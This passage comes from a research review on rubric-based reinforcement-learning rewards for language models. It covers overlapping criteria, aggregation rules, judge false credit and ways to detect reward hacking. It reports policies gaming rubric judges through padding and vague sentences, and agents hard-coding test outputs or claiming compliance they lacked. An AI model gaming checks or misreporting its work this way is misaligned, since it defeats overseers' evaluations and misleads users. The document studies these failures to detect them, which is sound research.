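The gain of 2.8 is uncertain because it depends on which runs are compared. The researchers ran each method twice for the 4B medical policy and compared the later runs, which scored 25.9 with groups and 23.1 without. In the earlier runs, the method without groups scored higher, 26.2 against 25.1. Averaging the two runs of each method reduces the gain to about 0.9. All the other differences are smaller than the gap between the two runs without groups, so the evidence is mostly that they are in the same direction.

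If the effect is real, near-duplicates in ordinary rubrics help shortcuts keep earning reward, at least when training drops criteria at random. That wouldn't mean adding a near-duplicate to a fixed rubric makes gaming worse. Neither form of dropout removes double counting, since three copies still count three times whenever all of them are kept. The paper doesn't compare block dropout with deleting the extra copies or with correlation-aware weights.

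### Similar wording is a rough guide

The groups, like Qi and colleagues' redundancy score, depend on the cosine similarity of the criteria's text. Two criteria belong together if their similarity is at least 0.62, and criteria linked by a chain of such pairs form one group unless it grows too large. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* offers some support for this approach. After adjusting for each answer's overall quality, it found that the most similarly worded pairs were still dependent 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points more often than expected by chance. For the least similar pairs, the rate was within 0.7 points of chance.

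The published examples show mistakes in both directions. One rubric concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One group contains a criterion that the answer gives the peak age as 2 to 3 years, and another group contains a criterion that the answer states "2 to 3 years" in a separate sentence. If training drops the first group, the criterion in the second still rewards nearly the same content.

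Another rubric, for a question about rolling a die, groups the use of the probability formula with the final answer of 1/2. These need different evidence, since an answer can state 1/2 without any working. By the same logic, the method might group the figure for the baby's dose with the calculation behind it. Dropping the two checks in such a pair independently could work better. If each were dropped half the time, at least one would remain in 75% of steps, while a trick that passes only one of them would earn nothing in half of the steps.

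### Giving more weight to criteria that vary

POW3R, a 2026 method, keeps all the criteria and gives more weight to those on which the current replies differ most, since a criterion that every reply meets doesn't affect the update. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, however, the 8B medical policy trained with POW3R had a late score of 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. The training judge also wrongly credited more criteria with POW3R (42.2%) than with ordinary training (40.4%).

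The researchers suggest that POW3R puts more weight on the criteria that the policy is learning to game. When only one reply in 16 uses a shortcut, the marks on the criterion it satisfies barely vary. As the shortcut spreads to half of the replies, the marks come to vary as much as they can, so the criterion gains weight. Near-duplicates would gain weight together, because the same sentence changes the marks on all of them.

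This was a single run of a simplified version, without the original's smoothing over time or balancing between categories of criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* reports the opposite result, with POW3R 0.9 points ahead of ordinary GRPO on average. That study used the stronger judge and measured how many criteria the answers met on familiar kinds of rubric. Weighting by variation may therefore help when most marks are right and do harm when a growing share is wrong.

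### Rewriting the criteria instead

Dropout does not fix a faulty criterion. Several other methods change what the rubric requires or how the judge applies it, but none deliberately adds near-duplicates.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a way to find and repair gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that is meant to pass every criterion while failing the task. The model that will judge answers during training checks that the answer passes, and a quality judge that cannot see the rubric checks that the flaw is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

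In one of their examples, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. They fix this by adding a criterion for Paris's location. For the fever rubric, the same procedure might add a criterion against false claims about cold baths.

This method adds coverage, and its instructions require criteria that don't overlap. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. Average accuracy at picking the better of two answers, across nine test sets, rose from 70.1% to 77.1%. It reached only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer that had them.

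The evidence on gaming is indirect. Yang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with their repaired rubrics and another with rubrics from the method in *Chasing the Tail*. They tested both on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The model trained with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics had a slightly higher win rate, 40.0% against 39.6%, but a lower one after a statistical correction for length, 31.9% against 33.6%. This suggests that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding.

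Anyone who repairs a rubric before training can only anticipate what the policy will do. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of replies to a prompt, each pairing a reply from the current policy with one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. A further step removes duplicates and large overlaps, leaving about eight new criteria.

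Rezaei and colleagues also add criteria that cover what the existing list misses. Some of these target gaming, such as one that requires the response to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". They prove that the error in the training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so extra copies of the listed ones wouldn't lower that limit.

The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0% with the better of two versions. After correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. The study doesn't measure gaming directly.

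New criteria don't help if the judge awards marks on them for content that isn't there. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric*. To test for it, they took 1,000 replies that had earned a mark on a criterion. GPT-5.5 then removed everything the criterion required, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the mark 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%.

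These figures suggest that near-duplicates might achieve little with such a judge. Even if each of three near-duplicates had an independent 82% chance of keeping its mark, a reply without the content would keep all three marks 55% of the time. If the judge made the same mistake on each wording, the figure would be close to 82%.

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the reply satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. The three questions overlap because they concern the same requirement, but a single judge answers them all in one call and could make the same mistake on each.

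The method also rewrites vague criteria during training, without adding requirements, and adjusts the weights. A separate small model then tries to answer factual questions using only the policy's reply, which provides a second measurement.

Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 under ordinary GRPO. Removing the content and support scores, along with a related limit on the total reward, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. Retraining from scratch on the final rubric reached only 9.0, so the improved wording alone doesn't explain the gain. Each result comes from one run, and Fan and Yoon did not repeat the removal test with their three-score judge.

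Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, split the marking of replies to questions about images between a program and a judge. When a criterion has an exact answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the reply without seeing the correct one, and the program compares the two. The judge marks the remaining criteria. The rubrics include intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so they cover more than a check of the answer alone. The program makes existing checks harder to fool but doesn't add coverage or overlap.

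Yu and colleagues tested the marking system on 1,000 deliberately faulty replies. The table shows how often it wrongly gave credit to the two hardest kinds.

| Marking system | No final answer | Written to fool the system |
|---|---|---|
| With programs, correct values hidden | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without programs | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With programs, correct values and image visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

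On ordinary replies, all three versions were about 95% accurate, so a test on ordinary replies alone would have missed the difference.

Replies could still game these criteria when a program checked them. The system wrongly credited 21.4% of the program-checked criteria on replies written to fool it, compared with 13.7% of those that the judge marked directly. A program that compares the baby's dose with a table could also be fooled if a language model first had to find the dose in the reply.

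## Does the way marks are combined matter more than the number of criteria?

A second check of the baby's dose does little if the rubric adds its marks together, but it can block many false credits if a reply has to pass both checks. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 10% of replies that lack a correct dose and wrongly rejects 5% of replies that have one. If the mistakes are independent, a bad reply passes two near-duplicate criteria only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. In general, the chance that both marks are wrong is

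p² + φ·p(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each criterion and φ is the correlation between their mistakes. At a correlation of 0.8, a bad reply passes both criteria 8.2% of the time, hardly less often than it passes one.

Requiring both marks also penalises good replies, because a mistake on either criterion now denies them credit. If each criterion wrongly rejects 5% of good replies and the mistakes are independent, requiring both wrongly rejects 9.75%.

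| Dose criteria | Average credit without a correct dose | Average credit with one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 95% |
| Two, marks added at half weight each | 10% | 95% |
| Two, both required, independent mistakes | 1% | 90.25% |
| Two, both required, mistakes correlated at 0.8 | 8.2% | 94.05% |

Conjunctive aggregation gives credit for a group of criteria only when a reply meets all of them. For yes-or-no marks, this is the same as taking the minimum, a rule that had mixed results with reward models. Conjunctive aggregation gets harsher as the group grows. If each criterion independently has a 5% chance of being wrongly marked as failed, a reply that meets every criterion gets credit 60% of the time in a group of ten and 21% of the time in a group of thirty.

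The rule also rewards an improvement on a hard criterion more than an equal improvement on an easy one. Suppose the referral, dose and warning signs form one group with three quarters of the fever rubric's weight, and the policy meets them 20%, 30% and 90% of the time, independently. Meeting the warning-signs criterion ten percentage points more often adds 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0045 to the expected reward, while the same improvement on the referral adds 0.020. Under a plain sum, each would add 0.025.

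### Grouping the criteria of a medical rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests conjunctive aggregation in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics of about 30 criteria and evaluated the policies on two measures. The rubric score measures how well answers meet HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness uses separate physician-written criteria that were never used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the reference judge for both.

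Their method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric into two to five groups before training. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, and the training judge gives that description a single yes or no. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups:

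| Group | Share of weight | One way to fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 25% | Presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 51% | Giving only benign explanations |
| Examination and tests | 15% | Leaving out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 9% | Using unexplained jargon |

The last column gives examples from the failure clauses, which cancel a group's credit whatever else the reply contains. Some clauses forbid things that were not in the original list, such as recommending a needless high-risk test. ProRubric therefore adds new checks as well as changing how marks are combined.

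Giving a group of criteria a single mark doesn't remove double counting, since three near-duplicates still add three criteria's weight to their group. The near-duplicates also can't fail separately, because the judge reads them together, so the two-copy calculation applies only loosely.

These are the results for the 4B policy, averaged over three training runs:

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
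|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

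Training on the weighted sum of the criteria raised the rubric score but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of that loss. In the feverish baby example, the ProRubric policy's reply was half as long as the weighted-sum policy's and met both of the physicians' criteria.

However, the table doesn't show that strictness causes the improvement. Partial credit and a single rating for the whole list both did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, and the single rating had also done best for Gunjal and colleagues. With all the better rewards, the judge never scores a criterion alone and adds it to the rest. The 2.3-point effect of the failure clauses is also within the variation between runs.

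Putting the whole rubric into a single group gave every reply the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled sets. Those sets provide no training signal for GRPO, a drawback that the appropriateness score doesn't reflect.

### Did the weighted sum cause the damage?

Shortening the answers did little to raise appropriateness, even though length was an obvious possible cause. The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote almost four times as much as the untrained model, but halving the maximum length, which made its answers 42% shorter, raised appropriateness only to 27.1. Changing the weights didn't help either. Appropriateness was 25.3 in the run mentioned earlier, which gave duplicates no weight.

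A KL penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness to 49.3 left the rubric score at 28.4. ProRubric with a weaker penalty reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on the rubric, a reasonable compromise if appropriateness matters most.

Changing the reference judge affects the size of the fall more than its direction. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the weighted-sum policy 14.4. It gave 22.4 to the policy trained on the original criteria in groups and 20.3 to ProRubric's policy. Grouping still helped, but rewriting the criteria, as ProRubric does, brought no further gain.

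The researchers also examined the rewards before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
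| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, gain an unexplained term and still score higher. Grouping the criteria stopped the term from raising the score. But deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under any of the rewards, perhaps because many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit to lose. A developer could test near-duplicate criteria in the same simple way, by checking whether one vague sentence raises several marks at once.

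Another experiment allows a rough comparison between changing the combining rule and adding a criterion. The researchers added one heavily weighted criterion to every rubric, requiring the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The comparison favours the new criterion because it is almost the same as the physicians' criteria. Even so, the missing requirement seems to have mattered about as much as the combining rule, and making both changes worked better than making either alone.

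### Where grouping fell short

None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The same was true of an 8B policy, which scored 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the weighted sum and 45.8 with ProRubric. ProRubric still adds up the marks of its groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another, and extra material still raises the score. Answers averaged 9,800 characters after ProRubric training, up from 3,000 before.

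Fine-tuning on existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, did better on both measures, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and matching ProRubric on HealthBench, but it lowered scores on a science exam. Mild selection by a rubric may therefore be safe where prolonged optimisation isn't, though the training method also differed.

The results differed by subject. For this comparison, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness, such as avoiding repetition, and 200 prompts per subject. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

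| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Merely naming an item raises the reward most in medicine, where many criteria check whether an answer mentions something. Science criteria more often require a derivation, and 195 of 300 edits that merely named an item in science answers left the reward unchanged. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the wording of the criteria mattered more than the grouping. The researchers have no explanation for the improvement in writing.

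Conciseness can also be the wrong goal. On ResearchQA, where a good answer covers many findings, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9.

### Strict rules and noisy marks

A strict rule did worse than a plain sum when Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, applied it to criteria that depend on each other. In the fever rubric, whether a parent could measure out the dose matters only if the reply states a dose. Their method, GEAR, has a language model map such dependencies for each rubric before training. When a prerequisite looks doubtful, GEAR reduces the dependent mark:

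adjusted mark = mark × (q + (1 − q)λ)

Here q is the estimated probability that the reply meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit kept if it doesn't. Suppose the judge gives "easy to measure" 0.9 but gives its prerequisite, "states a dose", only 0.3, and λ is 0.2. "Easy to measure" then adds 0.9 to the score under a plain sum, nothing under a strict gate, and 0.40 under GEAR.

The average scores on three benchmarks, each over three training runs, were:

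| Policy | Plain sum | Strict gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The strict gate discards valid credit whenever the judge wrongly rejects a prerequisite. On 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. ProRubric may avoid some of this loss because its judge assesses a group as a whole, so one doubtful mark doesn't automatically cancel the others.

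Most of these scores measure how well answers meet a rubric, so they could miss the kind of harm that the physicians' criteria revealed. But people who compared answers without knowing their source also preferred the answers from GEAR to those from the plain sum in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference. Clearer criteria account for part of the gain. Writing the prerequisite into each dependent criterion while keeping the plain sum raised the average score for the two policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

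GEAR handles prerequisites but not repetition, so two near-duplicate criteria with no dependency between them would still count twice. Repetition could do more harm than double counting under a harsher rule from Yu and colleagues, which sets the reward to zero if a reply fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. A half-met dose requirement would leave the reward intact if the rubric listed the requirement once as essential, but could reduce the reward to zero if it were listed twice.

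Even a plain sum doesn't give equally weighted criteria equal influence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure a criterion's influence by how much higher the judge scores replies that meet it than replies that don't. If that difference is 0.9 for one dose check and 0.3 for another, the first has three times the effect on the average reward. But equalising the differences made rankings worse, partly because it magnified errors on the criteria that the judge marks least clearly.

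The researchers also found that yes-or-no marks discard a lot of information. Summing a small judge's continuous scores ranked every reply correctly in 75% of groups. When they converted those scores to yes or no, the figure fell to 31%, partly because many replies tied.

### Marks as evidence about one quality

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* replaces the sum with an estimate. Its method, Rubric Response Theory, treats the marks as evidence about a single underlying quality, much as some exams estimate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Each criterion has a difficulty, the quality at which a reply has an even chance of meeting it, and a discrimination, which is how sharply that chance rises with quality:

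chance of meeting the criterion = Φ(a(z − b))

Here z is the reply's quality, b is the difficulty, a is the discrimination, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's wording, and keeps learning from new marks during training. The reward is the most probable quality given all the marks and a starting assumption that most replies are near average.

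Two replies that meet the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards. Surprising marks affect the estimate most. If the model gives a reply a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it moves the estimate nine times as strongly as failing it. That makes sense when the mark is right, but it could also give an especially large reward to a shortcut that fools the judge on a hard criterion.

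The method multiplies probabilities to combine the marks. This assumes local independence, which means the marks are unrelated once the reply's quality is known. Near-duplicate criteria break this assumption. If one vague sentence earns three marks for dose, the model counts them as three separate signs of quality.

Suppose one reply contains only the vague sentence, while another has the emergency referral and the warning signs but no dose. If all criteria have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across replies, the estimates are:

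| Dose criteria | Vague sentence only | Referral and warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| One | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Three near-duplicates | +0.19 | −0.19 |

The near-duplicate criteria reverse the order, as they would in a plain sum. Learning the discriminations might not fix this, because near-duplicates predict each other's marks well and the model could therefore overestimate how informative they are.

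When the researchers checked the assumption, as described earlier, they found this problem mainly among similarly worded criteria. Their method doesn't correct for it, but they suggest modelling the dependence in future work.

The training gains were modest. Averaged across four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than with a weighted sum. For the other two policies, the difference was between −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run. For all three policies, the typical answer was shorter than under the weighted sum on every dataset, which might indicate less padding. But, as noted earlier, the study's scores provide little evidence about gaming.

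A test with artificial judge errors is more relevant. The researchers compared the updates that corrupted and clean marks would produce, on a similarity scale where 100 means the same direction. When errors affected only 30% of the criteria, a version of Rubric Response Theory was 5.1 points closer to the clean update than simple counting was. When the judge was too lenient towards longer replies, the version was 1.2 points further away than counting and did worse in all 19 comparisons. This leniency raises marks on many criteria at once, and the model cannot distinguish that from higher quality.

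## Can overlap hide gaming, and how would one notice?

Three marks for the dose are better evidence than one only if the judge doesn't make the same mistakes on all three criteria. Suppose half of all replies contain the correct dose, and the judge credits all of those and 30% of the others. If its mistakes on the three criteria are independent, 97% of replies with all three marks contain the correct dose. If it makes the same mistakes on all three, 77% do, the same as with a single criterion. If training then teaches the policy a vague sentence that always earns all three marks, and only one reply in ten still gives the correct dose, the share falls to 10%, even though every reply still gets a perfect score for the dose.

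The three marks also agree more often as the shortcut spreads, and they always match once every reply contains the vague sentence. A developer who relies on agreement will therefore trust the marks most when they are least reliable. Clearer wording may not solve this. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

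### How many of the new marks are wrong?

Mahmoud and colleagues measured false credit during training by comparing the training judge with a panel of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in medicine and in science, once with a weak training judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical marks and 76% of science marks. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

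Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited at that point but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If ten equally weighted criteria gained a mark and the whole panel rejected four of them, the rate would be 40%.

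With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. For larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

HealthBench scores differed similarly between the judges. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and was still 31.6 at the last test.

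The exploitation rate doesn't count a false mark if even one panel member also gives it, so a shortcut that works on several judges can go undetected. The panel can also be wrong when it disagrees with the strong training judge. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with human experts on both met and unmet criteria, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored 80.

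The exploitation rate could also rise without more gaming, because it covers only new marks. Some new marks appear by chance, because the policy wrote a different reply or the judge changed its verdict, as judges sometimes did when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated identical requests. As real improvements run out, these chance marks make up a larger share of the new ones. But the HealthBench score fell, so this probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the rate.

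### The same mistakes from different judges

The four runs produced 53,447 false marks that the whole panel rejected. A language model described why each one happened, and another sorted the descriptions into the three types of mistake mentioned at the start. The last column of this table is my inference about overlap.

| Mistake | Share | Example from the fever rubric | Overlap that might catch it |
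|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The reply names the medicine but not the amount | A criterion for the missing part alone |
| Inferring something unstated | 34.6% | "Dose by weight" earns the mark for a figure | A program that looks for the figure |
| Matching the topic or a related idea | 29.4% | General advice about fever medicine earns the dose mark | A question that only the correct dose answers |

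A near-duplicate might catch none of these if the judge misreads both wordings in the same way.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false marks as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. So a second judge would probably make the same kinds of mistakes, though not necessarily on the same replies.

### What judges prefer without the rubric

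Comparing two sets of marks on the same rubric cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out, so Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel to compare answers from the original and trained policies without seeing the rubric. They did this for the medical policy trained with the strong judge, where false marks were least common.

Judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without it preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4%. They also rated each quality from 1 to 7:

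| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Length probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, average length rose from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones tended to meet more of the first kind of criterion, with a correlation of 0.53, but length had no such relationship with the second kind. Writing more can therefore be a shortcut to meeting several criteria at once, even when they cover different things.

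The longer answers also contained more false claims. But meeting more of the content criteria had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

The judges without the rubric were still told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions may have strengthened the preference for the original policy. On HealthBench conversations, the overall rating fell by much less, 0.24 points.

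### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three expensive judges isn't always available, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten replies to each test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. It then calculates how probable those replies are with and without the rubric:

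gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A gap of −0.3 means that each token is, on average, about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. A gap closer to zero means that the policy is more likely to write, without the rubric, what it would write if it could see the criteria.

Those replies are hard to match. Before any training, the medical policy earned 75% of the available reward from the panel when it could see the rubric and 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric to only 38% at its peak.

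In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, while the training judge's reward kept rising. However, the benefit of stopping early was small. Across medical policies of three sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

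The gap measures progress towards answers written for the same rubric, so it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though the panel preferred the original policy's answers when judging without the rubric. Overlapping criteria would not correct this. If three criteria cover the dose, a policy given the rubric may write more about the dose, and moving towards those answers would count as progress.

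### Holding back a second wording

Overlap could also help a developer detect gaming. The developer would reward one wording of a requirement during training and keep two other checks out of the reward, one a near-duplicate and one that works differently. No published training run appears to have tried this exact test, so the example below is hypothetical and uses invented numbers.

For the dose, the three checks might be:

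- **Rewarded wording.** The training judge marks "The reply gives the correct dose of fever medicine".
- **Held-out near-duplicate.** The same judge marks "The parent learns the right amount of medicine to give".
- **Held-out different check.** A small model that sees only the reply and the baby's weight says how many milligrams to give, and a program compares its answer with a dosing table.

The developer runs all three on new replies before and after training. The table shows the percentage of replies that pass.

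| Result | Rewarded wording | Near-duplicate | Different check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 25 | – |
| Near-duplicate lags | 80 | 40 | 30 | The policy is gaming the rewarded wording |
| Only the different check lags | 80 | 78 | 30 | One shortcut earns both wordings |
| All three rise | 80 | 78 | 72 | More replies give the correct dose |

In the second row, the policy might have learned to repeat the phrase "correct dose". In the third, it might have learned to write a confident but vague sentence that the judge accepts under either wording. Overlap hides gaming here, because a developer who had only the two wordings would see 80% and 78% and conclude that the replies had improved.

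The last result is good news about the dose, but the reply as a whole may not be better. It could now be three times as long or include a false claim about cold baths, and checking the dose would reveal neither. Finding such problems requires something like the comparison without a rubric, or the physicians' held-out criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

### Making the comparison fair

A lag in the held-out check is weak evidence of gaming if that check was always harder to pass. The developer can test this beforehand by adding the correct dose to some replies and seeing how many pass each check. Removing the dose from good replies shows how often each check wrongly passes replies that lack it. In Fan and Yoon's removal test, both judges still gave most of the marks after the required content was removed. A check that passes replies without the dose this often is of little use for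 detecting gaming.

Two of Fan and Yoon's methods could also be adapted for a different check. One uses a small reader like the one in the example. They keep only multiple-choice questions that the reader can't answer without the policy's reply, so that its own knowledge doesn't inflate the score. The other adds a second version of each prompt with one relevant fact changed. For the fever rubric, the baby might weigh six kilograms in one version and nine in the other, and a policy that gives the same dose to both must be wrong at least once. But Fan and Yoon use both methods in training, so a policy trained their way could learn to game them too.

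A near-duplicate can also seem to confirm the first wording because the judge's verdicts depend too little on the wording of either. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while keeping the answers the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 17% of answers from one model and 32% from another. This judge is small, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Still, adding a reversed criterion such as "The reply does not give the correct dose" would be an easy extra test. If a judge often marks both this and the original as met, its agreement on two similar wordings is weak evidence that the reply meets the criterion.

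Random variation in the marks is another complication. *JudgeSense* (2026) gives judges 880 items under two versions of the same instructions, and notes that the effect of wording is hard to separate from the judge's own noise. A developer can measure that noise by marking the same replies twice with the rewarded wording. Random changes in both directions mostly cancel out in a pass rate, so comparing pass rates is safer than counting disagreements. The replies should also be new, because those favoured in training will have received more than their share of lucky marks.

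Most research on paraphrased rubrics studies judges rather than training. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini scored texts with the original, reordered and paraphrased versions of a rubric. Results tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than for one that first converted it into a fixed scoring specification. Training a policy could produce larger differences between wordings, because it reinforces replies that score well under the wording used for the reward.

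### What held-out checks have caught

Programming studies offer closer evidence, since visible tests correspond to rewarded criteria and hidden tests to held-out ones. The agents in these studies revise their code to pass the visible tests but do not update their weights.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. The hidden tests resemble near-duplicates of the visible ones because both came from the same pool. On 145 clearly specified problems, Anthropic's Claude Code produced seven solutions that passed every visible test by hard-coding answers or using a rule that didn't work in general. The hidden tests caught four of these but missed three because the whole pool was too weak to expose the rule. The hidden tests also wrongly flagged two honest attempts. Across the solutions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a language model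 that read the code missed no known cases and raised one false alarm.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses visible tests that check each feature of a program separately and hidden tests that combine the same features without adding any requirements. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each command worked alone but couldn't use the results of the others.

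Another agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Instead, it stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, which scored 97% on those tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search discarded it because the table had a higher visible score.

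The database and the compiler both show a large gap, but only the compiler involved a deliberate trick. The agent that wrote the database may have been unable to make the features work together. A lag in the dose example would be ambiguous in the same way, since the policy might have learned to state a dose without learning to calculate it. Reading some of the replies is the obvious way to tell whether the policy is gaming the reward. Some lag is also normal. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, most runs did at least slightly worse on hidden data, but the typical gap was larger in runs that a judge labelled as gaming.

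In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a policy trained with a rubric-based reward ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or self-assessment, and in 56 of those endings it claimed that the answer followed the instructions. Yet an exact check showed that the policy failed 63% of the requirements about capital letters. Many failures came from text it had added around an otherwise acceptable answer. A claim of compliance could mislead a judge however the criterion is worded, but it would not affect a program that checks the letters.

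A result in which every measure rises is harder to interpret. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that two judges from different model families confirmed the gains from training without using the rubric. It concludes that gaming the rubric could not have produced this result.

A held-out check can miss gaming, because a shortcut can also appeal to judges outside training. In one of the planted-bias experiments by Wang and colleagues, a policy that learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without the bias. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to difficult requests, with 10.5 against 8.5. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as the held-out check would have concluded that the biased training was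 better.

### Does holding criteria back waste them?

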